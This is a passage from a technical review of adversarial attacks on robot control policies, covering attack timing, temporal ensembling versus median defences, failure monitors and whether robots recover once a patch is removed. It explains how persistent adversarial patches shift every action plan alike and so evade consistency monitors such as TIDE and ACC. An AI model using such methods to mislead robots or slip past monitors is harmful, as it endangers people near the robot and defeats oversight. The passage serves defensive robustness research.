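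In the one-equation model with λ, the robot removes a fixed fraction of its error at each step, so equal pushes at every nth step produce an average error exactly 1/n of that under constant pushing. If lost reward were proportional to error, attacking every fourth frame would cause exactly a quarter of the loss from attacking every frame. The loss in the experiment was smaller. Small errors may barely reduce the reward, for example because a pole that leans slightly still counts as balanced. Attacks on consecutive frames may also do extra harm by removing the clean images that the agent needs to correct itself. The scores fit both explanations.

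A physical patch in front of a wrist camera is likely to be visible for a stretch of consecutive frames, which is closer to the half-episode patterns than to evenly spaced frames. The stretch may come at the start of the reach or just before the grasp, depending on where the patch lies.

### Does an early attack do more harm because of memory?

All four agents scored lower when the attack covered the first half of the episode than when it covered the second, by 0.054 to 0.117. *ARB4WM* attributes this to memory. According to this explanation, an early attack corrupts the agent's internal state, which continues to affect decisions after the images are clean again. When the attack comes in the second half, the agent already has a good record of what has happened so far, and the attack has less time to do damage.

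The last part of this explanation does not depend on memory. An early attack may topple a walking robot, which then has to get up before it can earn more reward, so it would lose reward in the second half even with a perfect memory. An attack in the second half cannot take away reward the robot has already earned.

The scores allow a rough estimate of the lasting damage. Let A be the reward lost during the first half while the attack is running, C the reward lost afterwards because of it, and B the reward lost when the attack runs only in the second half. For Dreamer, with a clean score of 1, A + C = 0.252 and B = 0.198. The difference is

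0.054 = C + (A − B)

If the attack is equally harmful in both halves while it is running, A equals B, and the lasting damage C is 0.054. That is about a quarter of the 0.217 that the agent would lose in the second half if the attack continued. But A could easily be larger than B, because early in an episode an agent may still be getting into the position where it earns reward, and an attack could delay this. C would then be smaller, possibly zero, in which case the early attack would do more harm only because of its timing. If A is smaller than B, C is larger than 0.054. Which of these happened can't be determined from the published scores, because they cover whole episodes. Plotting the reward at each step after the midpoint would show how quickly the agents recovered.

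Any lasting damage could be in the memory, the physical state or both. The results for attacks on every fourth frame are some evidence against the memory explanation. *ARB4WM* suggests that the agents do well under this pattern because clean images correct the internal state. If three clean frames repair most of the damage to the memory, the memory damage from the first half of the episode should also disappear soon after the midpoint. This argument isn't conclusive, because hundreds of altered frames in a row might push the internal state much further from the truth than a single one does, and recovery might take longer.

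To test whether an attack's lasting harm is in the agent's memory or in the physical state, an experiment could change the memory and leave the physical state alone. *ARB4WM* resets the agent's internal state at the start of each episode but never at the midpoint. A midpoint reset could itself hurt performance, since the agent would briefly forget, for example, how fast the pole is moving, so the researchers would also have to reset it in an episode without an attack. A cleaner method, possible in a simulator, is to run a second copy of the agent's memory during the attacked episode, giving it the same actions but clean images. At the midpoint, the agent would switch to the copy and continue from the physical state that the attack had produced. If it then did as well as an agent that had never been attacked, the harm was in the memory, and if it did as badly as it had without the switch,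 the harm was in the physical state. Zhang and An did something similar when they kept the frames from a pause out of their robot's memory, and its success rate recovered.

Another test is to attack a policy without memory, such as OpenVLA, which acts on the current image alone. If an early attack on it does more harm than an equally long late one, corrupted memory can't be the reason. In the closest published experiment, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced a patch after the first 10 to 40 frames. But they also designed the patch from those frames, so its timing and quality changed together. To measure the effect of timing, they would have to design a single patch from all 40 frames, introduce it at different moments in different episodes, and remove it after the same number of steps each time.

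## How overlapping action plans spread or absorb a corrupted frame, 2023 to 2026

A policy without memory can still act on an old image, because the robot may carry out the last action of a chunk long after the camera took the image used to predict that chunk. The effect of one corrupted image therefore depends on how often the robot queries the policy and on what it does when two chunks contain different actions for the same moment.

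### One bad image under three designs

The original OpenVLA reads one image and returns one action, so a bad image corrupts one action and the next query uses a new image. *OpenVLA* (2024) mentions action chunking only as a possible future speed-up. However, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured 0.33 seconds per action on a data-centre graphics processor, so on a real robot one bad image could determine the arm's movement for a third of a second.

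OpenVLA-OFT, Kim and colleagues' faster version of OpenVLA, uses no new image until the robot has executed all eight actions in a chunk. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) addresses this with a monitor that can interrupt the chunk.

Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, introduced a third design with ACT, one of the two policies that Huang and colleagues later attacked. The robot queries ACT at every step, so the chunks overlap, and for each moment there are several predictions made from images of different ages. The robot executes their weighted average, which is called temporal ensembling:

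a = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ,  wᵢ = exp(−m·i)

Here a₀ is the oldest prediction for that moment, a₁ the next oldest, and so on, so the oldest has the most weight. With chunks of 100 actions at 50 actions a second, a bad image affects the arm for two seconds. If m = 0.01, the weight of the prediction from that image grows from about 0.6% of the total when it is new to about 1.6% when it is the oldest, then drops to zero.

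To compare the designs, suppose a chunk has eight actions and a bad image shifts every action predicted from it by 8 mm in the same direction. The bad image arrives at a random step, and the ensemble uses equal weights.

| Design | Chance that the policy uses the bad image | Actions affected | Error in each | Total if used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action per query | 1 | 1 | 8 mm | 8 mm |
| Chunk of 8, executed in full | 1 in 8 | 8 | 8 mm | 64 mm |
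| Overlapping chunks of 8, averaged | 1 | 8 | 1 mm | 8 mm |

Averaged over many randomly chosen frames, the total error is 8 mm for all three designs. Executing a full chunk concentrates the error in a few large mistakes, while temporal ensembling spreads it over many small ones. But an attacker who knows when the robot queries the policy can spoil every full chunk by altering one image in eight.

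The totals apply when actions are relative movements, as in LIBERO, because errors in relative movements add up. ACT predicts absolute joint positions, so a wrong target displaces the arm only until a correct one replaces it. The arm would then be 8 mm off for one step with single actions, 8 mm off for eight steps with a full chunk, and 1 mm off for eight steps with averaging.

In tests on VLA models, Xu, Shang and colleagues (*SilentDrift*, 2026) found that the harm from an attack grew with the number of actions executed per query. They also showed that a slow, steady drift passes through temporal ensembling almost unreduced.

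Querying the policy as often as possible can hurt a robot's performance even without an attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *VLA Knows Its Limits* that success first rises and then falls as the robot executes more of each action chunk. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) shows that executing either many or few actions per query can cause problems on a real arm. In one cube-stacking attempt, a robot that executed 50 actions per query carried on after missing its grasp. With 5 actions per query, it grasped the cube but then stalled.

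*What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains one cause of stalling. Its π0.5 policy barely moved the arm during the first few actions of each chunk. When the robot queried the policy again too soon, the scene had hardly changed, so the policy predicted the same slow start and the arm stalled. An earlier, less-trained version of the policy worked best with 5 actions per query, and the later version with 15. A defender who runs fewer actions per query to limit the damage from a bad image may therefore make the robot worse at its task.

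Some systems join chunks smoothly instead of averaging them. Real-time chunking, one method that Li's team tested, makes each new chunk agree with the overlapping part of the previous one. This may carry some of the error from a corrupted chunk into one predicted from a clean image, though the team did not test it under attack. *ChunkFlow* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism, that blending overlapping chunks reweights mismatched predictions without correcting their errors.

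### Why chunks help cloned policies

Zhao and colleagues argued that chunking helps by shortening the effective horizon. A policy that predicts 100 actions at once makes a hundredth as many decisions, so it has fewer chances to make an error. In their simulated tasks, the average success rate without ensembling rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, then fell slightly with longer chunks. Ensembling added about 3 percentage points.

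Lazzati and colleagues tested this explanation using *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as one that predicts single actions, so it gets no benefit from a shorter horizon. Yet on 90 LIBERO tasks, the best delayed policies succeeded in 94.0% of episodes, compared with 89.2% for chunking and 68.9% for single actions based on the current image.

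Old images help partly because of how people demonstrate tasks. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators paused at the handle for several steps before pulling. The camera image looks the same throughout the pause, so a policy that uses only the current image can't determine when to pull. An image from before the pause gives a better indication.

Old images also reduce compounding error because they show the robot before it had strayed as far, so they look more like the demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues proved that in some smooth systems, the loss of a policy that uses the current state can grow like 2^H over H steps. With a chunk or a delay of k steps, the loss grows at most like (k+1)^(H/k). For H = 20 and k = 10, the first is about a million and the second is 121. The result requires the policy to predict the demonstrator's actions accurately over the whole chunk.

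Delay explained only part of chunking's advantage. In Tool Hang, a precise simulated task, the best chunking policy succeeded in 75% of episodes, the best delayed policy in 52% and the single-action policy in 28%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to *implicit ensembling*. A chunking policy learns to predict each action from images of many different ages, so it acts like a group of slightly different predictors. When they chose the image's age at random at each step, success reached 72%. These random delays also matched or beat chunking in three tasks on a real arm. At 50 to 60 actions a second, however, delayed policies could no longer match chunking, and the robot did better when it executed short runs of actions together.

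Averaging the predictions with equal weights succeeded in only 42% of Tool Hang episodes, but on every other task it beat chunking or came within about five points of it. Temporal ensembling can therefore reduce task success even without an attack.

None of these experiments included an attack, and an attack can make old images less reliable than new ones. Suppose a policy acts on images that are five steps old, and a patch is in view for ten steps. The first five actions after the patch appears are unaffected. The next ten are wrong, and the robot carries out the last five of them after the patch has gone.

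### The mean and the median

*Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) is the most detailed study of temporal ensembling under attack. It uses diffusion policies in simulation, including on the Lift, Can and Square tasks that Kalra and colleagues attacked. In the main setting, the robot queries the policy every two steps, and seven or eight overlapping predictions cover each moment.

The attack corrupts bursts of consecutive queries, for example two out of every seven. It slightly changes each attacked image to make the policy's prediction as wrong as possible. Temporary faults such as glare or dropped camera frames can also corrupt a few consecutive images.

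A weighted mean offers little protection against such bursts. Suppose five clean predictions for the next forward movement are 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0 cm, and two corrupted ones are −4 cm. With equal weights, the mean is (5.0 − 8.0)/7 = −0.43 cm, so the arm moves backwards. If the corrupted predictions were −400 cm, the mean would be about −114 cm. Even one bad prediction can shift the mean by any amount if it is extreme enough.

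The median is 1.0 cm, the middle value when the predictions are sorted: −4, −4, 0.9, **1.0**, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1. It would still be 1.0 cm if the corrupted values were −400. If a third prediction were corrupted, changing from 1.0 to −4, the median would be 0.9, still a clean value. If a fourth also changed to −4, the median would be −4.

The median of M predictions stays between the smallest and largest clean predictions as long as the number of corrupt predictions, q, is less than M/2. There are then too few corrupt values to push the middle of the sorted list past every clean value, however large they are. If exactly half are corrupt, this guarantee fails, because the median is the average of the two middle values, and one of them may be a corrupt value outside the clean range.

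Jiang takes the median of each action component separately, so the resulting action is usually not one that any single query predicted, though it was generally close to one of them. In 53,704 time steps where some but fewer than half of the predictions were corrupted, the median never left the clean range. The weighted mean left it in 81% to 93% of those steps.

These are the success rates when the robot queries the policy every two steps, based on 50 to 200 episodes per condition:

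| Queries corrupted in every 7 | Can, mean | Can, median | Square, mean | Square, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| 3 | 33.5% | 67.5% | 67% | 84% |
| 4 | 22% | 30% | 41% | 60% |
| 5 | 8% | 14% | 38% | 38% |

The largest gain was on the can task with three corrupted queries in every seven. Across 200 pairs of episodes with matched starting conditions, the median succeeded where the mean failed 78 times, and the mean succeeded where the median failed 10 times. The guarantee doesn't hold at every step in this condition, because eight overlapping predictions can include the end of one burst and the start of the next, which makes four of the eight corrupt.

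The median did at least as well as the mean in all 25 combinations of task, policy and attack, and significantly better in 15. Without an attack, the difference ranged from −4 to +7 percentage points and was never statistically significant.

Jiang describes the usual weights as favouring the newest prediction, the reverse of the formula that Zhao and colleagues gave. But with m = 0.01 and eight predictions, the largest weight is only about 7% larger than the smallest. In one can-task test, averaging with equal and unequal weights gave the same 60% success rate. Using only the newest prediction gave 48%, although with 50 episodes the difference from averaging could be chance. Averaging may therefore absorb some of the harm from a corrupted burst, but taking the median absorbed much more.

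Querying the policy more often also seems to help. When the attack corrupted a third of the queries on the can task, the robot using the mean succeeded in 52% of episodes if it queried the policy at every step, and in 32% if it queried only every fourth step. With the median, the rates were 82% and 56%. Each rate comes from 50 episodes.

The median also helped ACT, the second type of policy in the study. The attack that worked well on diffusion policies made ACT fail every time with either the mean or the median, so Jiang weakened it. Under the weaker attack, ACT succeeded in 1% of episodes with the mean and 59.5% with the median when two of every seven queries were corrupted, but it always failed when four were.

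Blank camera frames can cause this kind of failure without an attacker. When two of every seven queries received blank frames, success on the can task fell from 100% to 51%, and using the median raised it to 69%. The median recovered a smaller share of the loss than it did under attack, because a policy that receives a blank image often predicts an action that is wrong but still within the range of the clean predictions. With three blank queries in every seven, success was only 12% without the median and 18.5% with it.

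### Two defences against two kinds of attack

Jiang also tested a defence that retrains the part of the policy that processes images to make it less sensitive to a patch. On the can task, this recovered 44% of the success lost to a previously published patch that stayed in view throughout the episode, but only 7% of the success lost to a more strongly optimized patch. The retrained policy was less sensitive, but the stronger attack could compensate.

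The median still recovered 75% to 82% of the loss from the burst attack when the attacker did ten times as much optimization. Retraining barely helped against those bursts, but it was the better defence against the published patch. With that patch, the retrained policy succeeded in 53.5% of episodes, while the median did no better than the mean, at 19%.

The study tested only one example of each kind of defence, on two families of policies, in simulation. The robot always queried the policy at a fixed interval, but on a real robot the interval can vary. The median also needs overlapping predictions. The original OpenVLA makes only one prediction for each moment, and OpenVLA-OFT executes each chunk in full, so neither has overlapping predictions. π0 predicts further ahead than it executes, but it discards the rest because its developers found that temporal ensembling hurt performance.

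### Small pushes in the same direction

An attacker who can't push the median out of the clean range can still choose where it falls within that range. In the example with three corrupted predictions out of seven, the clean values lie between 0.9 and 1.1 cm, so the attacker can shorten a 1 cm movement by 1 mm. Over 20 such steps, the arm ends up 2 cm short if the policy does not correct the error. If the policy removes a tenth of the gap at each step, the gap never exceeds 1 cm.

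Jiang simulated the strongest possible attacker of this kind, who could set the corrupted predictions directly instead of altering images. On the square task, with three of every seven queries corrupted, success was 83.5% when the attacker moved the median as far as possible at each step, regardless of the previous step. It was 65% when the attacker pushed in a consistent direction from one step to the next.

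The consistent attacker did more harm in all four conditions, although the difference was statistically clear in only two. As in the λ example, small errors in the same direction added up. The robot still completed most episodes in every condition, so the median limited the damage but did not eliminate it.

### A shift that every plan shares

The median can limit the effect of a few bad predictions, but it can't correct an error that all of them share. A patch that stays in view looks much the same in every image, so it can shift every prediction by a similar amount. If it subtracts 2 cm from each of the five clean predictions in the example, they become −1.0, −0.9, −1.0, −1.1 and −1.0 cm. The predictions agree as closely as before, and both their mean and their median are now −1.0 cm.

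Several proposed failure monitors check whether successive plans agree. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) measures the squared difference between a new chunk and the averaged plan from one step earlier, a score called TIDE. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares the overlapping parts of consecutive chunks, relative to how fast the robot is moving, to produce a score called ACC. Both scores are based on the idea that a failing policy keeps changing its plan.

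Jiang proved that a shift common to all predictions is invisible to this kind of monitor. Let aᵢ and aⱼ be two predictions for the same moment, and let b be the shift. Then

(aᵢ + b) − (aⱼ + b) = aᵢ − aⱼ

The shift cancels, however large it is. Comparing a prediction with the mean or median doesn't help, because b moves the mean and the median by exactly b as well. For the same reason, neither the mean nor the median can remove the shift. (ACC also divides by the range of movement within a chunk, so the proof applies to it only if b stays roughly constant over the steps it compares.)

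In the experiment, a patch cut success on the can task to 4%. Jiang set the alarm thresholds from 500 clean episodes, following the rules in the two original papers. TIDE never raised an alarm, and ACC raised an alarm in 2% of episodes.

The proof doesn't fully explain this result. An exact common shift would have left the monitors' scores unchanged, but attacked episodes scored higher than clean ones in 85% to 96% of random pairs. The patch therefore seems to have caused some extra disagreement, but too little to cross the thresholds. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold for TIDE so that only about one frame in a thousand from successful episodes exceeds it. A lower threshold might have caught more of the attacks, but with more false alarms.

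Monitors can still detect an attack that persists across queries. When Jiang altered the image separately at each query, the predictions moved in similar directions but by different amounts. Every attempt at the can task failed, and both monitors, TIDE and ACC, raised an alarm in 98% of episodes. On the square task, where success fell to 18%, TIDE raised an alarm in 30% of episodes and ACC in 92%.

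A monitor that also uses a reference outside the current plans might do better. Seligmann and colleagues combine ACC with a second detector that compares the policy's internal response to an image with its responses to the training images. The proof does not cover the second detector, because a patch could change the internal response even if all the plans agree. But Jiang did not test that detector against the patch.

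The proof also assumes that the patch has affected every overlapping prediction, which takes time if the patch appears partway through an episode. With seven predictions per moment and a query every two steps, the median can filter out the first three corrupted predictions, but four are a majority. The patch therefore starts to control the arm about six steps late, or 0.3 seconds at 20 steps a second. If it is in view for only three queries, the median can filter out its effect.

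After a longer exposure, the same delay slows the robot's recovery. When the patch disappears, the old corrupted predictions outnumber the new clean ones until the fourth clean query, so the median keeps following the corrupted plan for about six more steps. A weighted mean returns to the clean plan gradually, over seven queries. With either method, the robot can discard the old predictions as soon as the patch disappears, as Zheng and colleagues' system does when it restarts the policy after a failure.

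## Whether a policy recovers once the patch is gone: the 2026 experiments

A robot can lose the ability to finish its task even when nobody has tampered with its camera images. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated arm for a set number of steps. The policy kept issuing commands as usual, but the arm could not carry them out properly. The researchers then released the joint and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot completed its task.

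They plot this result as a curve without giving the numbers, and they do not say whether the locked steps counted toward the step limit, so part of the decline could come from lost time. Their other experiments give a better idea of the size of the problem. The VLA model π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of LIBERO episodes with a healthy arm, and in 48.4% on average when one of the seven joints stayed locked throughout. Success depended heavily on which joint was locked. It was 87% for one of the joints near the gripper and zero for the joint that mainly raises and lowers the arm.

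A locked joint can make a task impossible, so Jo and colleagues also increased the friction in one joint at a time, which leaves every position within reach. At the highest friction they tried, π0.5 averaged 55.1%. They found that a robot with a locked joint ends up in different states from a robot whose commands are disturbed with random noise. The kind of disturbance may therefore matter as well as its size, and an experiment on adversarial patches has to separate the two.

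Wu and colleagues ran such an experiment in September 2026. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT with a type of patch introduced by Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. The patch targets the part of the model that converts the image into an internal representation. It makes that representation differ as much as possible from the clean one and changes how it matches the written instruction. The robot moves wrongly as a side effect, since the patch is not designed to cause any particular movement.

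Wu and colleagues first left the patch in view for whole episodes, as most earlier studies did. Success fell from 91% to 9% on LIBERO-Long and from 94% to 20% on LIBERO-Goal. With a patch of random pixels instead, success was 80% on LIBERO-Long and 95% on LIBERO-Goal. They then measured how many episodes the robot could still finish if the patch disappeared partway through.

### Returning to the same instant

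The patch misleads the policy more at some moments than at others, so the researchers timed its removal from the onset, t*. This is the first boundary between action chunks at which the patch causes a sustained action deviation. They removed the patch at t* or one, two or five chunks later. A chunk lasts 0.4 seconds, so the longest exposure after onset was two seconds. The median onset came at step 10 on LIBERO-Goal, the first boundary they evaluated, and at step 58 on LIBERO-Long, six chunks later.

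When the patch is removed at a chunk boundary, the next action comes from a new query with a clean image. No corrupted actions are still queued, and OpenVLA-OFT has no memory of earlier images, so any remaining harm must come from the physical state or from having too few steps left to finish the task.

To compare the attack with other disturbances, Wu and colleagues needed to run several continuations of the same episode. Repeating the episode isn't reliable because identical closed-loop runs can end differently, so they saved the simulator's state and restored it exactly.

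An ordinary snapshot is not enough for this. LIBERO runs on a physics engine called MuJoCo, whose basic state holds the time and the positions and velocities of the joints and objects. At least three things that can affect the next movement lie outside it:

- the target that the low-level motor controller is steering toward
- the gripper's current command, which changes gradually over several steps
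- the engine's starting guess for its contact calculations, which it takes from the previous step

A copy without these starts in the right place but can drift away from the original.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, used state restoration without an adversary to find out when a failing episode stops being recoverable. They replayed 3,000 continuations from saved moments, and the arm's joints followed the recorded path exactly every time. A stricter test still found that, in tasks with artificial camera noise, the policy received different images in the replay than in the original run. They corrected this and reran the affected episodes. Reproducing the arm's movement therefore does not prove that a restoration is complete.

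Wu and colleagues could check the restoration using the clean branch, a continuation of the episode that never contained a patch. This branch succeeded in 100% of episodes at every removal point. A faulty restoration would probably have caused at least a few of these runs to fail.

Without an attack, OpenVLA-OFT completes 91% of LIBERO-Long episodes, so the chance of a perfect score on 77 randomly chosen episodes is below one in a thousand. The comparison evidently includes only episodes that the robot can finish without an attack, which keeps its ordinary failures out of the recovery rates.

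Every branch restored at the same boundary had the same number of steps left, whatever disturbance came before. With the usual limit of 520 steps on LIBERO-Long, removing the patch at step 98 leaves about 420. In the clean branch, the remaining steps were enough to finish for a robot that had spent the whole episode on the task.

### Four comparisons

The clean branch is the first of four comparisons. The second is the random patch, which covers part of the view without adversarial content. If the random patch did as much lasting harm as the adversarial patch, the cause would be blocking part of the view.

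The other two controls disturb the robot's actions. In the error-matched control, the action error is as large as the one the adversarial patch caused. In the fixed-direction control, the error keeps the same direction from chunk to chunk, so it adds up, as in the λ example. Wu and colleagues matched each comparison by task, starting state, random seed and patch placement.

They call the difference in recovery rates the adversarial excess:

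E = R_control − R_adversarial

If the robot recovers in 90% of episodes after a matched control and in 40% after the patch, the excess is 50 percentage points, which measures the lasting harm the patch does beyond the control's.

Other studies use controls that match the attack's visual properties instead of the size of the action error it causes. In *RefCloth* (2026), the attack is a tablecloth with an adversarial texture, designed on OpenVLA-OFT and tested on π0 and π0.5. It lowered their success rates by 62.5 and 43.75 percentage points compared with an unoptimized cloth. Random textures of matching strength and variation had a much smaller effect, so a strong pattern alone doesn't explain the drop. The study doesn't show whether an equally large action error from another source would have lowered success as much. It also doesn't test recovery, because the cloth stays on the table until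 the episode ends.

### Recovery by length of exposure

The table shows the share of episodes in which the robot went on to succeed. It omits the clean branch, which succeeded every time.

| Suite | Patch removed | Episodes | Adversarial patch | Fixed-direction control | Error-matched control | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | At onset | 77 | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| Long | 1 chunk later | 75 | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
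| Long | 2 chunks later | 74 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Long | 5 chunks later | 69 | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |
| Goal | At onset | 93 | 96.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Goal | 1 chunk later | 92 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 94.6% | 97.8% |
| Goal | 2 chunks later | 92 | 75.0% | 92.4% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| Goal | 5 chunks later | 89 | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

After two seconds of the patch's influence, the robot finished 25 of 69 LIBERO-Long episodes, compared with 60 after the fixed-direction control, 62 after the error-matched control and 66 after the random patch. The failure rate was 50.7 percentage points higher with the patch than with the fixed-direction control (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3). On LIBERO-Goal, it was 46.1 points higher. The difference was positive on all ten LIBERO-Long tasks and on nine of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, and zero on the tenth, so a few unusual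 tasks can't explain the average.

This is the clearest evidence so far that an adversarial patch can do lasting harm. It also shows that an attack can still affect a policy without memory after the attack ends, which the first-half attacks on agents with memory left open.

Removing the patch still helped. Among LIBERO-Long episodes that the robot can finish without an attack, at most about 10% (9 of 91) succeeded with a permanent patch, compared with 36% when the patch disappeared after two seconds. The comparison is rough because the two sets of episodes are not identical.

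On LIBERO-Long, the robot failed in 22% of episodes even when the patch disappeared at onset. The patch had probably been in view for several chunks by then, and deviations too small or too brief to count as the onset had already moved the arm. The random patch also caused a few failures when removed at onset. On LIBERO-Goal, where onset usually came at the first boundary, the robot had seen little of the patch and recovered nearly every time. The exposure times in the table count from onset, so the total time in view can be longer.

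The robot's position at the start of a disturbance can also affect the outcome. In *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), policies coped better with a corrupted camera view when the corruption began partway through a motion than when it began beforehand. Moving the robot back to an earlier position as the corruption began removed this benefit and lowered every policy's success rate by 3.0 to 20.4 points. A robot that is already partway through a motion has less left to do with corrupted images. The same patch can therefore have different effects when it starts at step 10 and at step 58, so the two suites in the table are not directly comparable at a given number of chunks.

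The number of episodes falls from 77 to 69 on LIBERO-Long and from 93 to 89 on LIBERO-Goal. An episode counts at a removal point only if every branch has a valid state there, and a branch that has already finished presumably has none. Losing these episodes can distort a comparison if they differ from the rest.

Here the distortion is too small to remove the effect. Even if all eight missing LIBERO-Long episodes would have recovered after the adversarial patch and failed after the fixed-direction control, the recovery rates would be 33 and 60 out of 77, or 43% and 78%, which still leaves an excess of 35 points. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark of changes that occur partway through an episode, avoids the distortion in its test of sensor corruption by counting all 300 assigned cases, including those that never reach the moment of change, but these unaffected cases dilute the measured effect.

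### A weaker model

Wu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on the original OpenVLA, which generates its actions piece by piece, as a language model generates text. It performs poorly even with a random patch in view, so the random patch is a demanding comparison. When they removed the patches at onset, the robot recovered in 10 of 34 episodes (29.4%) after the adversarial patch and 19 of 34 (55.9%) after the random one. At the latest removal point, it recovered in 1 of 33 episodes (3.0%) after the adversarial patch and 14 of 33 (42.4%) after the random one.

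The excess over the random patch grew from 26.5 points at onset to 39.4 points (95% confidence interval 24.2 to 57.6) after the next five chunks. This growth is weaker evidence than the result for OpenVLA-OFT, where the excess rose from 16.9 to 59.4 points.

This test shows that the adversarial patch does more lasting harm than a covered view. It had no error-matched or fixed-direction control, so an ordinary disturbance that caused the same action error might have done just as much lasting harm. The two models also share a backbone, so they are not independent examples of VLA models.

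### Why the robot gets stuck after the patch

The adversarial patch caused action deviations that were more consistent in direction than those caused by the random patch. Wu and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity between the deviations at consecutive chunk boundaries. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On LIBERO-Long, it averaged 0.813 for the adversarial patch and 0.370 for the random patch, equivalent to angles of about 36° and 68°. On LIBERO-Goal, the averages were 0.699 and 0.241.

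This consistency is not surprising, given Jiang's results with a patch that stayed in view. It also makes the errors add up. If five deviations are equal in size and their similarity fades by the same factor with each further chunk, their sum is 4.3 times as large as one deviation when the cosine between neighbours is 0.813, and 3.0 times as large when it is 0.370.

The consistent direction of the deviations can't by itself explain why the robot recovered in only 36% of episodes after the adversarial patch. In the fixed-direction control, the deviations were all in exactly the same direction, so five of them added up to 5 times the size of one, yet the robot recovered in 87% of episodes. Wu and colleagues conclude that the cause is some other property of the path the attack produces, which they don't identify.

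One possibility is that the patch affects a part of the action where errors are especially harmful. If an action has seven components, a shift of 0.1 in each gives the same average action deviation as a shift of 0.7 in the gripper command alone. The small shifts might move the arm slightly off course, while the gripper shift could close the gripper in mid-air, which was the decisive mistake in the episodes that Tae and Lee traced.

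The direction of the arm's movement may also matter, as it did in the two-system example of Simchowitz and colleagues. A steady upward push might do little harm, while a push toward a neighbouring bowl could leave the arm where the policy reaches for the wrong object.

The patch may also block the policy's own corrections, so that the patch's effect depends on the robot's position, unlike a push fixed in advance. To test this, researchers could record every deviation the patch causes and apply the same deviations to an unattacked robot in shuffled order. This would preserve their sizes, directions and affected components but remove their link to the robot's position. If the robot still failed to recover, that link would not be the cause.

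Contact with objects may also help explain the failures to recover. On LIBERO-Long, the robot spent an average of 8.9 steps touching the scene under the adversarial patch, compared with 3.9 under the random patch and 0.5 in the clean branch. The extra contact may have moved objects or trapped the arm. However, contact was negligible on LIBERO-Goal, where recovery fell almost as far, to 39.3%. Contact may therefore contribute in some tasks, but a robot can also fail to recover without it.

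### Out of time or out of reach

Wu and colleagues count an episode as recovered only if the robot finishes within the steps it has left. All the failures were timeouts and every object stayed in the workspace, so they conclude that the attack mostly left the robot unable to finish in time and rarely changed the scene irreversibly.

That conclusion is plausible, but running out of steps is weak evidence for it, because a robot with no chance of completing the task would also run out of steps. All 262 failures that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recorded were timeouts. In one, the robot dropped a block somewhere hard to reach and kept trying to pick it up until the episode ended. Similarly, a bottle lying on its side is still in the workspace, but the policy may never have learned to pick one up from that position.

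The equal step budgets also don't make up for lost progress. The robot in the clean branch gets closer to its goal during the 40 steps after onset, while the attacked robot may move away from it and then need more steps to come back.

The lost time alone could be enough to cause a failure on LIBERO-Long. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, note that the default step limits are just above the length of the longest demonstration in each suite, with as few as 15 spare steps on LIBERO-Long. Most tasks need fewer steps than the longest demonstration, so the typical margin is wider. A useful fifth control would be a robot that stands still for 40 steps. If it failed often, much of the lasting damage would be due to delay. The fixed-direction and error-matched controls suggest that delay doesn't explain all of the damage, since those robots also lost some progress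 and usually recovered, but they may have lost less than the attacked robot.

Landeg and Tambe tested whether robots that fail without an attack succeed when given more time. Doubling the LIBERO-Long limit from 520 to 1,040 steps raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points across three VLA models, so the extra time did not fix most of these failures.

The share of failures that extra time resolves depends on the model, though. With the doubled limit, π0.5 succeeded in 94.7% of episodes, so a gain of even 2.3 points would mean that the extra steps had resolved about 30% of its failures. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, succeeded in 61%, so a gain of 3.7 points would mean that they had resolved less than 9%. Wu and colleagues' sample contains only episodes that the robot can complete without an attack, so extra time might help more in those episodes than it does for robots that were already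 struggling.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues show that the number of steps a robot is given to recover clearly affects which states count as recoverable. For each failed episode, they restored saved states and estimated whether the robot still had a reasonable chance of success from any of them in the steps that remained. They then repeated the estimate with a new limit equal to the length of a typical successful episode. This changed the classification of 29 of the 55 failed π0.5 episodes. In the 27 episodes that had a last recoverable moment under both rules, the median moment came 30 steps later under the new limit. The exact numbers are uncertain because the test predates their correction of the image mismatch.

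A policy that always gives the same action for the same image may stall in a position where its predicted movement is close to zero, and extra steps would not help. The robot might need a change of position to start moving again.

Two studies of ordinary failures support this. When a failure seemed likely, Landeg and Tambe had the arm retrace its recent path and try again. This cut failures on LIBERO-Long by 19% to 48%, depending on the model, even though retracing does not put moved objects back where they were. So some of the damage in a failing episode is in the arm's position, which a robot can undo.

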